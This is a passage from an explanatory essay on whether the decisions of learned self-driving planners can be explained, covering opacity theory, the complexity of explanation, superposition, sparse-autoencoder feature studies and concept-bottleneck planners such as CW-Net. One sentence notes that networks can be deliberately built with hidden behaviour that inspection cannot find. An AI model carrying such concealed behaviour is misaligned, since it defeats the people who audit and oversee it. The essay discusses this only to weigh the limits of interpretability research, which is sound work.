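Ratti gives an example from psychiatry. A psychiatrist who chooses cortical thickness as an input to a diagnostic program knows what the program is using. If the network constructs its own inputs from brain scans, those inputs may measure something with no clear meaning in psychiatry. The embeddings in Waymo's software pose the same problem. One number in an embedding might combine the wetness of the road, the height of the sun and the spacing of parked cars in a way that helps predict braking but matches no concept a driver uses.

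Humphreys and Alvarado asked in 2017 whether some representations might be "permanently unknowable". If so, decisions that depend on them have no explanation that a person could understand, and the software is unexplainable in principle. The intermediate view requires only the weaker claim that people could understand the represented quantity if someone pointed it out, but that nobody can find it.

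The lack of a word is poor evidence for either claim, because people can learn new concepts. The invented quantity above has no name, but a sentence was enough to describe it. A quantity built from 300 factors, none of them dominant, would be much harder to grasp.

Ratti thinks Humphreys is too pessimistic about human control. In earlier work on cancer genomics, Ratti and a colleague concluded that biologists could not translate machine-learning models into explanations of how a cancer works. The models performed better with more features, but an explanation with more parts was harder to follow. Biologists could still use such a model to sort tumours into types, because they could compare its results with clinical and laboratory measurements. Engineers can likewise test whether a planner stops at red lights without knowing what its internal numbers mean. Such tests are a good reply to the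 worry that people have lost control of these systems, but the cancer example supports Humphreys on whether people can explain them.

### Which kinds of opacity tools could remove

Jenna Burrell (2016) identified three sources of opacity, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) lists as secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Only the last prevents even a company's own engineers from understanding its software. Burrell attributed this kind of opacity to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and human-scale reasoning.

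In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel classifies opacity by which of three kinds of knowledge is missing. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm a system follows, meaning the high-level rules that turn its inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data involved. Creel gives the example of a balloon-borne telescope whose data is corrupted when cosmic rays flip bits. Nobody could discover this by reading the program, just as nobody could discover that way that a car braked because of a faulty camera.

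Any of these kinds of transparency can be present without the others. For example, an engineer who traces every unit's response in a small network can see how the code runs. Creel points out that the engineer still lacks functional transparency, because nobody wrote down the rule the network learned.

Slowing the computation down would not give people the explanation. Humphreys described simulations as too fast for people to follow, but Creel replies that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to watch. People understand such a calculation afterwards by reading the code and the logs.

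Researchers disagree about whether training is also opaque. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) treats the training procedure as transparent, since students write their own versions of it, and only the trained network as opaque. Stein and Raidl reply in effect, in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), that someone can know the procedure without understanding what happens when it runs. The course of training is sensitive to the starting weights and the training data, and each update affects later ones. Removing these properties would change how networks learn, so Stein and Raidl suspect that some of this opacity is irreducible. But people can sometimes explain what a network does without knowing how training produced that behavior, as Pomerleau did with the roadside grass.

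The following table applies these distinctions to a car.

| What is missing | Example | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The company withholds the weights | Disclosure, voluntary or required by law |
| Technical skill | A passenger cannot read the logs | Training, or a clearer display |
| Knowledge of the run | A camera fault caused the stop | Better recording of data and hardware |
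| Knowledge of the learned rule | Nobody knows what makes going costly | Better analysis tools, if people can state the rule |
| A human concept for an internal number | The number tracks an unfamiliar mixture | Better tools together with a new concept, if people can learn it |

Tools are most likely to fail in the last two rows, where the outcome depends on facts about the network that nobody yet knows. Writers who call neural networks opaque "in principle" sometimes overlook this. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) uses the phrase for systems that no human may be in a position to understand, and its possible causes include mathematics that people do not know yet. A system opaque only for that reason is not yet explained, and may become clear once someone does the mathematics.

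A tool can succeed without making the whole planner understandable at a glance. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) describes the philosopher Zerilli's distinction between fathomable and intelligible models. A model is fathomable to the extent that a person can immediately see how it gets from inputs to outputs. It can be intelligible without being fathomable if people can decipher each relationship inside it, much as a mechanic can follow a manual too long to memorise. Intelligibility in this sense may be the most that anyone can reasonably hope for from a large planner.

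### How hard the search can be

Computer scientists have measured how hard it is to find certain kinds of explanation. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies models that take a list of yes-or-no facts and return a yes-or-no answer. A sufficient reason for an answer is a set of facts from the input that guarantees that answer, whatever the other facts are. If "red light ahead" and "light faces this lane" together guarantee that the car stops, they are a sufficient reason for stopping. Shorter sufficient reasons are more informative because they show that more of the scene is irrelevant.

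Barceló and colleagues proved the following result for networks of ReLU units, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise:

Given a network, an input and a number k, deciding whether the input has a sufficient reason of at most k facts is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

The class NP contains problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, as with a completed sudoku. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would belong to NP if the computer could also get an instant answer to any NP question. A complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in its class. If some widely believed conjectures are true, no method can answer the question for every network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size.

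The difficulty comes from having to search twice. Suppose 60 yes-or-no facts describe a scene and an engineer wants a sufficient reason made up of five of them. There are about 5.5 million possible sets of five. For each set, the other 55 facts can combine in 2⁵⁵ ways, or about 36 million billion. A computer that ran the network a million times a second would need more than 1,100 years to confirm one correct set by trying every combination. Cleverer methods can often skip most of this work, but the theorem implies that no method can do so for every network.

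Barceló and colleagues compared three kinds of question across three kinds of model. In the table, "fast" means in polynomial time, and coNP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a counterexample.

| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
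| Does this set of facts guarantee it? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

In one row of the table, the problem is hard even for decision trees, which are usually considered easy to interpret. For neural networks, the table also shows why some explanations are much easier to confirm than others. Engineers can check that removing the reflection would have made the car go by running the planner once on the edited picture, but to check that the reflection guarantees a stop, they have to show that there is no scene in which the car sees it and drives on. Finding the smallest change that would have made the car go is still hard in general, but the passenger can learn something useful from a larger one.

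Finding an explanation can be harder when the facts in it need only make a decision probable than when they must guarantee it. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) describes a result by Arenas and colleagues about decision trees. A computer can quickly find a sufficient reason, which is a set of facts that guarantees the decision, from which no fact can be dropped. The same task becomes NP-hard if the facts need only make the decision probable. When a guarantee is required, the computer can try dropping the facts one at a time, because a fact it cannot drop now will still be needed after others are dropped. This method can fail when the decision need only be probable, since dropping two facts together may work even if dropping one of them does not.

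Researchers who look inside networks often search for circuits, which are small parts of a network that reproduce some behaviour by themselves. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham analysed the computational complexity of that search in a 2025 conference paper, which *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites. Even confirming that a circuit is correct can be hard. If a network outputs yes exactly when its input solves a certain puzzle, an empty circuit that always outputs no matches the network on every input if and only if the puzzle has no solution, so confirming the circuit requires proving that no solution exists.

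### Why a network trained on roads may be easier

The networks in these proofs are unusual. Barceló and colleagues show that ReLU units can act as logic gates. When all inputs are 0 or 1, a unit that computes max(0, 1 − x) turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, and a unit that computes max(0, x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) outputs 1 only if all n inputs are 1. Enough of these units can reproduce any logical formula, so a network can contain a hard puzzle. For the smallest-change question, the puzzle is to put cameras at as few junctions as possible so that every street has a camera at at least one end. Anyone who could always find the smallest change quickly could also solve every such puzzle quickly.

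This kind of hardness is worst-case, which means that every method fails on some networks, but not necessarily on a given planner. Barceló and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work and call for an analysis of what makes models difficult to interpret in practice. Scheduling problems are also NP-hard in general, yet airlines produce crew rosters, partly because real schedules have helpful structure and partly because a roster can be good enough without being optimal.

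Both reasons could apply to planners. Similar road scenes usually call for similar driving, and nothing in ordinary driving data obviously leads a network to encode puzzles about cameras. Engineers can also accept a short reason that isn't the shortest. They can ignore impossible scenes, such as a light that is red and green at once, so a set of facts that works in every possible scene may be enough. But someone then has to specify which scenes are possible, which is difficult on city streets.

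None of this proves that explanations of real planners are easy to find. Depth may make the search harder. Barceló and colleagues show that, under a further assumption about complexity classes, the smallest-change question is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six, when the weights have few digits. People can also deliberately build networks with hidden behaviour that no feasible inspection can find.

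Developers also keep replacing their networks. Wood and Rebera note that a company may retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the old one. An explanation that takes two years to find is of little use if the company replaces the software every two months, unless most of the explanation still applies to later versions.

### Several explanations for one stop

Even a successful search may leave engineers with more than one answer, because a single decision can have several sufficient reasons, as Barceló and colleagues note. Suppose a simple planner stops whenever it detects at least five of ten warning signs, and it detects all ten. Any five of them are a sufficient reason for stopping, and there are 252 ways to choose five from ten. Two engineers could each report a correct reason of the shortest possible length without naming any of the same signs.

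These reasons do not conflict, because the rule "any five of the ten" covers them all. But someone who knew only one of them could easily mistake it for the whole explanation.

A variation on the empty junction shows how this can mislead an experiment. Suppose that stopping carries a penalty of 0.31. Going carries a penalty of 0.28 on a clear road, 0.34 if either the reflection or the parked van is present, and 0.40 if both are. With both present, the car stops. It still stops when engineers edit out only the reflection, and again when they edit out only the van. They might conclude that neither mattered, although either was enough to stop the car. To discover this, they would have to remove both at once, and a scene with 60 objects has 1,770 pairs to try.

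Accounts of what happens inside the network can be harder to tell apart. Suppose two of the planner's internal numbers are a and b, and

cost of going = 0.30 + 0.02a + 0.02b.

One engineer says that the planner has two warning signals, a and b, and adds them. Another says that it has only one, p = a + b, and that the difference between a and b does not matter. The second engineer's formula, 0.30 + 0.02p, always gives the same cost as the first engineer's. Both also correctly predict that raising a by one inside the network will raise the cost by 0.02, so no measurement of the cost can settle how many signals there are.

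The engineers could look instead at what makes a and b change. If a rises only for red lights and b only for brake lights, it is natural to describe them as two signals. If both respond to the same mixture of things, the choice of description may be a matter of convenience. A planner with 384 numbers in its query allows far more descriptions of this kind, so a faithful explanation may not be the only one. This undermines any claim to have found the only true description of how a network works. It matters less to the passenger, since both engineers predict the same driving.

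Explanations that make the same predictions on every test so far but predict different driving elsewhere are more dangerous. "The car stops for red patches at traffic-light height" and "the car stops for any bright patch at that height" may both fit a thousand recorded scenes. They make different predictions for a white lamp at that height, so engineers can show the planner one and discard the explanation that fails. If 20 yes-or-no facts described every scene, a computer running the planner a million times a second could try every combination in about a second. With 60 facts, it would need more than 36,000 years. Such explanations are therefore a lasting problem only where finding a scene that separates them would take too long.

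The Alignment Research Center conjectures that a striking regularity in a network's behaviour has an explanation and is not just a coincidence. It calls this the computational no-coincidence principle. Suppose a planner preferred stopping in every one of a million varied scenes with a red light. Training would explain how the weights came to have this effect, but not how they produce it. If the conjecture is right, the mechanism that engineers are looking for exists.

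That would be a reason to keep searching, but it would not guarantee that a person could understand the result or that only one description would fit. It would also help most with regular behaviour. If a car stops once at an empty junction because of a neon sign in a shop window, that is not a striking regularity, and the principle does not assure the passenger that anyone will find out why it happened.

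## The case that the explanation is in the network and needs better tools

Many interpretability researchers agree that nobody can yet explain a learned planner, but expect that to change. They point out that engineers can see far more of a neural network than neuroscientists can of a brain. Engineers can record every number, repeat a decision exactly, and alter one part to see what happens. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, says in *on optimism for interpretability* that everything inside a model is observable "if we just knew how to look".

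People can observe something completely without understanding it, so the case depends on what the tools have found. In driving, the first findings were about NVIDIA's steering network.

### What NVIDIA's heat maps left out

A year after describing that network, by then called PilotNet, NVIDIA's engineers tried to find out which parts of a camera picture made it turn the wheel. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car* (2017), Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues produced heat maps whose bright areas mark the parts that seem to matter most.

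Each of PilotNet's five convolutional layers produces a stack of grids showing where different visual patterns occur in the picture. The engineers averaged each layer's stack into a single grid. They enlarged the top layer's grid to the size of the one below, multiplied the two, and repeated this down to the original picture, so the final grid is bright only where every layer was active.

The heat maps looked sensible. One highlighted lane lines and the bottoms of cars but not a line from a pedestrian crossing. Where the road had no markings, the maps highlighted parked cars or the grass at the edge. To check whether these regions controlled the steering, the engineers shifted them sideways in 200 pictures while leaving the background in place. The steering changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole picture, and much less when they shifted only the background.

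This is good evidence that the highlighted regions mattered, but it does not explain how PilotNet used them. Averaging the grids discards information about which pattern the network detected. The calculation also leaves out the three final layers, which turn the patterns into a steering command. Two networks with the same convolutional layers would therefore produce the same heat map even if one steered towards the grass and the other away from it. The shifting experiment does depend on the steering command, but it moved all the highlighted regions at once, with a 30-pixel margin around each. It could not separate the effect of a car from that of a lane line beside it.

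Bojarski and colleagues took the highlighted grass as a sign that PilotNet used the same cues as a human driver. Pomerleau's network also relied on roadside grass, and it swerved at a bridge. A heat map would have looked much the same for both networks. At the empty junction, a heat map might highlight both the red reflection and the parked van, so the passenger still wouldn't know which one stopped the car.

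### How two numbers can hold five features

Other researchers tried to find out what individual units detect. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that early work on image networks found units that detected wheels and fed into a unit that detected cars. But in language models, most units responded to an incoherent mixture of words and ideas.

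The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has numbers. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this by training tiny networks to store five features of differing importance in two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

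In the notation of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), such a network computes

x = W f

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Here f lists the true strengths of the features, each column of W is one feature's direction, and x is the pair of stored numbers. f′ is the network's estimate of f. The term b can subtract a fixed amount from each reading before ReLU sets negative results to zero.

Suppose the five directions, in order around the pentagon, stand for a red light, a wet road, a cyclist, a parked van and a low sun. If only the red light is present, at strength 1, the readings along the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The wet road and low sun seem faintly present although neither is there. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves zero for the four absent features, but it also lowers the red light's reading from 1 to 0.69.

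If a red light and a cyclist appear together, their directions add up to an arrow of length 0.62 that points exactly along the wet-road direction. The network then reads back a wet road, no red light and no cyclist. A wet road of strength 0.62 would produce the same two numbers, so no tool could tell the two cases apart from those numbers alone. Superposition works only if features rarely occur together. When it fails, the layer loses information that no tool can recover from that layer alone.

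Larger layers have room for many more features, because the number of directions that barely overlap grows exponentially with the size of the layer. Two random directions in a space of 384 numbers typically overlap by about 0.05, compared with 0.31 for neighbours on the pentagon. Interference still adds up when many features are active. If 24 features of equal strength pointed in random directions, the reading for an absent feature would typically be wrong by about a quarter of that strength. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), if a single linear map must recover every combination of active features, doubling the number that can be active at once requires a layer nearly four times as wide.

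The individual numbers in a planner's query may also be meaningless because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, no single number has a special role in the lists that transformer blocks update. An engineer could mix all the numbers together, adjust the next set of weights to undo the mixing, and get a network that behaves identically. Some combination of all 384 numbers in the query could still clearly represent a red light, even if none of them means anything by itself.

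If superposition is the main obstacle, the features may be orderly even though the network's numbers look jumbled. Elhage and colleagues hypothesise that trained networks roughly imitate much larger ones in which every feature has its own unit. People could then study one feature at a time and "reason about the model without fitting the whole thing in our heads". This possibility is the optimists' best reply to the argument that a complete explanation would be too long to understand. But Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far their findings in toy networks apply to real ones.

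### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

Mathematicians have shown that a short list of measurements is often enough to recover a much longer list of numbers if nearly all its entries are zero. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues draw on this work in a theoretical account of superposition and of how researchers can extract interpretable features. With a real planner, however, researchers don't know the features' directions in advance, so they train a sparse autoencoder to find them.

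Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced the version that Gagvani and colleagues later used on their one-camera planner. It works as follows.

1. Researchers run the planner on a camera frame and record the query x after one of the transformer blocks. They shift and scale its 384 numbers to a standard range.
2. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix W_enc, which gives one score for each feature.
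3. The autoencoder keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Gagvani and colleagues used k = 24.
4. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by its feature's direction and adds the results, which gives a reconstruction x̂.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the difference between x and x̂, and the process repeats with more frames.

In symbols,

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc x, k))

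x̂ = W_dec z

and training minimises ‖x − x̂‖², the sum of the squared differences between the query's numbers and their reconstructions.

If the autoencoder could use all 384 scores every time, it could copy the query without finding anything meaningful. Because it can use only 24, it does best when its directions match patterns that recur across many scenes. Earlier sparse autoencoders penalised total activity instead of fixing k. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, note that this penalty shrinks every active feature towards zero, much as subtracting 0.31 shrank the red light to 0.69. Keeping the largest scores avoids this shrinkage.

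Training involves no labels, so a person has to work out what each feature stands for, usually by looking at the scenes that activate it most. The name is a hypothesis, because a feature named "red light" might also respond to red umbrellas.

Gagvani and colleagues gave their autoencoder 384 features, as many as there are numbers in the query. Researchers normally use more features than the input has numbers. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), which applies the method to robots, explains that the extra features let each quantity have its own feature. If the planner's query holds more than 384 quantities in superposition, this autoencoder cannot separate them all.

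### Features inside a driving planner

Gagvani and colleagues trained an autoencoder for each of the planner's four transformer blocks on 415,663 frames from Waymo's open data. They focused their analysis on the last block, using another 106,360 frames.

They first looked for features that tended to be active in the same scenes. After setting aside 126 features that were active too rarely or too often to be informative, they linked any two of the rest whose activity had a correlation of at least 0.35. This produced four clusters with a total of 161 features. One cluster was most active when the car was turning left and another when it was turning right. The other two were associated with driving straight, one at low speed and one at high speed.

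When Gagvani and colleagues assigned each scene to its most active cluster of features, the clusters recovered the route command with 98.3 per cent accuracy, even though the autoencoder had never received the command as a label. A different clustering method put 94.3 per cent of the features in the same groups, so the result does not depend much on the method.

This is still a modest test, because the query starts out containing both the route command and the car's speed. The clusters show that the autoencoder preserved this information in an organised form, but not that it found anything the planner had worked out from the picture. The overall accuracy of 98.3 per cent is also high partly because most scenes involve driving straight. Accuracy was 99.8 per cent for straight driving, 92.9 per cent for left turns and 86.4 per cent for right turns. These figures imply that between 78 and 89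 per cent of the scenes were straight, and a program that always answered "straight" would have scored about that much.

To measure how much the features depended on the image, Gagvani and colleagues ran 9,000 images through the planner. They combined each image with three route commands and two recent histories, one for a stationary car and one for a car moving steadily at about six metres a second. They calculated how much of the variation in the features came from each input.

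| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with the other inputs | 18.5% |
| Route command alone | 26.1% |
| Recent motion alone | 24.0% |
| Route command and recent motion in combination | 16.9% |

The image therefore played a part in about a third of the variation. The 18.5 per cent means that the same change in the image affected the features differently depending on the route or the car's speed. A moving car, for example, should respond to a red light differently from a stationary one.

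The shares depend on the design of the experiment. Every image appeared equally often with each route command, but on the road the command is usually "straight", so it would vary less and the image might account for a larger share. A small share also doesn't necessarily mean a small effect on driving, because a red light could change only a few features and still stop the car.

### Turning a green light red

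Gagvani and colleagues next edited the pictures but left the route command and the car's recent motion unchanged, so any difference in the planner had to come from the edit. They used a vision-language model to propose changes to traffic lights, stop signs or pedestrians in 1,000 scenes, and an image generator to make the changes. This produced 615 edited pictures, including 193 in which a green light became red.

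In one of these scenes, the new red light strongly changed a small set of features, and the planner switched from driving forward to stopping completely. In another, an added stop sign changed a different set and shortened the planned path. This is much better evidence than the clusters, because the planner could have gotten information about the light only from the picture.

Some edits failed. The image generator put one stop sign in an odd place and deleted several parked cars, so any change in the planned path might have come from the missing cars. In another scene it added a clear stop sign, but the planned path barely changed.

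A feature may respond to a red light without affecting the brakes. The researchers tested for this with feature interventions, in which they raised one feature's strength, decoded the altered code into a new query, and ran the rest of the planner. They chose features that had responded most to three kinds of edit that should make a car stop: turning a light red, adding a stop sign and adding a pedestrian. Raising a feature by hand should increase braking if the edit had raised it, and reduce braking if the edit had lowered it.

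The braking changed in the expected direction in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in the other. A red light may stop the car through many features acting together, in which case we would learn little from raising one alone. Imperfect edits may also have weakened the result. Whatever the reason, someone who knew only that a feature responded to red lights could not reliably predict its effect on braking.

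Some individual features did much better. Gagvani and colleagues intervened on all 340 features that were active in at least one scene and measured six aspects of the planner's output. The table shows five of these. Its middle two columns describe the most controllable feature for each aspect, tested in the 64 scenes where that feature was naturally strongest. The last column gives the proportion of 270 features whose usual association with an output, such as being active when the car brakes hard, correctly predicted the direction of the intervention's effect.

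| Output | Effect of best feature, in standard deviations | Scenes with a consistent effect | Features whose effect matched their usual association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 0.72 | 100% | 56.7% |
| Sideways movement | 0.43 | 95% | 59.7% |
| Curvature of path | 0.47 | 64% | 40.3% |
| Gap between the two lowest costs | 3.03 | 83% | 58.1% |
| Spread of candidate paths | 0.65 | 100% | 61.5% |

Of the 340 features, the best one for braking made the car brake harder in all 64 scenes, so at least some features give engineers dependable control over the plan. But across all the features, what the car usually did when a feature was active was a weak guide to that feature's effect, and for curvature it was wrong more often than right. An engineer who names a feature by looking at the scenes where it is active may therefore be mistaken about what it does.

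The gap between the two lowest costs matters in close decisions such as the invented stop at the junction. Gagvani and colleagues trained the scoring network to predict each candidate's average distance, in metres, from the path that the human driver took. A cost of 0.31 for stopping and 0.36 for going would mean that the network predicted the stopping path to be five centimetres closer to the human's. Engineers know what the cost represents because they chose what the network should predict. They lack an account of how the network arrives at its predictions, and a feature that shifts the gap by three standard deviations is a reasonable place to look for one.

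The planner's scoring is not very accurate. The path it chose from 50 candidates was, on average, the 16.7th closest to the human's path. Gagvani and colleagues trained a small network to correct the costs using the autoencoder's features, which improved the average rank to 15.6 and reduced the error in the chosen path by 3.44 per cent. The same correction using the raw query reduced the error by 2.74 per cent. The features therefore made some useful information easier to use, but most of the improvement was possible with the raw query alone.

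All these tests were open-loop. Earlier studies cited by Gagvani and colleagues found that a planner can do well in open-loop tests using only the car's recent motion. Gagvani and colleagues tried to limit this shortcut by supplying the recent motion only at the start of the query, and the edited pictures show that the planner responds to the camera images. A closed-loop test, in which each plan changes the planner's next input, would show whether raising a braking feature makes the car stop smoothly or brake, speed up and brake again.

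Results from other machines make it less likely that this planner is a special case. According to Gagvani and colleagues, Swann and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on models that control robot arms and changed the arms' movements by intervening on individual features. Other papers apply similar tools to driving networks, including *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) and *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

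### How much the optimists expect to explain

The most prominent optimists work on language models, which are much larger than the planner Gagvani and colleagues studied. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts. Researchers have also begun to trace how features affect one another. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". A similar trace in a planner might show that the reflection in the shop window activated a feature for red lights, which led to a worse score for going.

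In April 2025 Amodei bet that within five to ten years interpretability would work like an MRI scan for AI, able to diagnose problems even in very advanced models. Anthropic aims to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Doctors can use a scan to find a tumour without understanding everything the body does, so Amodei's bet could succeed without anyone fully explaining a model. Eric Ho, Goodfire's founder, goes further and predicts that people will fully decode neural networks by 2028, according to Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. Both men run companies that hope to profit from interpretability.

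Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who led the 2024 work on sparse autoencoders, also wants full understanding but is more open about how far away it is. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao writes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise. Weaker measures do show progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity using about half a dozen channels and units. However, the team did this in new networks trained to be easier to read, and Gao only guesses that the method will extend to existing ones. Gao also concedes that full understanding may be impossible.

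A commenter on Gao's post argued that a complete explanation of a network certainly looks unattainable, because answering even one question with complete confidence requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the network that would change the answer. The commenter also noted that networks sometimes repair themselves when researchers disable a part, which makes such structure hard to rule out in practice. For a car, an engineer who has traced the effect of the reflection must also check that no other part of the planner would have stopped the car anyway. The editing experiment checks this for one scene but not for every junction, so the objection is much stronger against complete explanations than against local ones.

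In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped establish the idea that networks are tangled, rejected it. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the main evidence for this tangling, called superposition, and that people can now understand most individual units directly, without a sparse autoencoder. In preliminary checks on Qwen3-32B, a language model, about 90 per cent of the cases examined appeared to have one main job and about 7 per cent two related ones. Cammarata estimates that only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of units interpretable, by its most generous measure.

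Cammarata's explanation is that units grow offshoots during training. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished unit might think the things it detects were unrelated. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, gives an example from vision, in which a unit that responded to both cars and cats was detecting a V shape they share.

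Other researchers are unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the essay. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be right, because knowing what most units respond to is only a small part of knowing how they work together.

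Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages also depend on what counts as one job, and they come from language models. Another difficulty is that the 384 numbers in the planner's query probably have no individual roles to discover. The image-recognition results are more relevant to cars. Researchers had found almost no units they could easily interpret in the last layer of an older network called InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the units in that layer became easy to interpret. Engineers had introduced those improvements to help deep networks learn, and easier interpretation was a side effect.

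## The case for building the explanation into the planner

Cammarata's retrained image network became easier to read by accident, but some researchers want to make readability a goal from the start. They think planners are opaque because developers choose to let the last layers use whatever numbers reduce the error, when they could restrict those layers to named quantities. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged her colleagues to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes settings and use interpretable models instead. With such a model, nobody would have to search the finished network for features and guess what they represent.

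### Deciding through named concepts

The usual method is a concept layer, made of units trained to match named concepts. Koh and colleagues described the method in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), using X-rays of arthritic joints as an example. One network, g, turns the picture x into values for concepts such as "bone spurs". Another, f, turns those values into a prediction of how severe the arthritis is:

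ŷ = f(g(x))

The predictor f receives only the concepts, never the picture. A doctor who notices that the model has missed a bone spur can therefore correct that concept's value by hand and get a new prediction. Koh and colleagues found that such models made about as few errors as standard end-to-end networks.

At the empty junction, a planner with a concept layer might calculate

cost of going = 0.24 + 0.10 × (red light) + 0.04 × (restricted view).

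Suppose the red-light unit has a value of 0.9 and the restricted-view unit a value of 0.75. Going then costs 0.36 and stopping costs 0.31, so the car stops. If an engineer sets the red-light value to zero, the cost of going falls to 0.27 and the car drives through. Setting the restricted-view value to zero instead lowers the cost only to 0.33, and the car still stops. The engineer now knows, without editing any pictures, that the red-light value stopped the car, and anyone looking at the junction can tell that the value was wrong. But the formula has no term for a shop window, so to learn why the value was 0.9, the engineer has to examine g, an ordinary neural network.

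### Wrapping a planner that already exists

Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional applied this idea to a real car. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024; published in Nature in 2026) describes a Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, which modifies an already trained planner.

1. The engineers take a planner that scores candidate trajectories and remove its last scoring layer. They freeze the remaining layers, so that further training cannot change them.
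2. In place of the missing layer they put a concept classifier. It turns the output of the frozen layers into values for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist".
3. A new scorer takes the concept values and scores the candidates.
4. Training adjusts the new part to recognise labelled concepts and to copy the old planner's decisions.
5. While the car drives, a display shows which concepts are active.

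The original planner computes a score s(h) from the output h of the frozen layers. The wrapped planner computes f(c(h)), where c gives the concept values, so it can score two paths differently only if their concept values differ. The value of "close to cyclist" can differ, since one path may pass nearer to the cyclist than another.

MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the training set had 130 million examples, each with several labelled concepts. Momchil Tomov, a Motional engineer and one of the two senior authors of the CW-Net paper, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that CW-Net's driving performance differed from that of leading planners by less than 1 per cent.

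That result counts against the common assumption that a readable planner must drive worse. It doesn't show that the wrapped planner makes the same decisions as the original. Suppose each fails in 20 of 1,000 scenes, with no failures in common. Their scores are identical, but in 40 scenes one fails and the other succeeds. Those are likely to be unusual scenes, where people most want an explanation.

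### Three cases in a test car

Kenny and colleagues put CW-Net in a Motional test vehicle with a safety driver. In one case the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle ahead, although there was none. Tomov calls this a hallucination based on the planner's past training data, and writes that the display helped the team understand the fault and eventually resolve it.

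In another case, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist. According to MIT News, the planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and an emergency braking procedure stopped the car when it got too close. Tomov says other parts of the vehicle had detected the cyclist correctly. The driver had assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist, and took more care around the cyclist after the display indicated that it was not.

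The cyclist case is more convincing. A driver can't tell a car whose planner brakes for cyclists from one whose backup system does the braking until the backup fails. The display showed the difference, and a later analysis confirmed that the backup had done the braking. In the cone case, removing the cone proved the driver wrong, but the display could have been wrong too, because something else in the scene might have both stopped the car and activated the "approaching stopped vehicle" unit.

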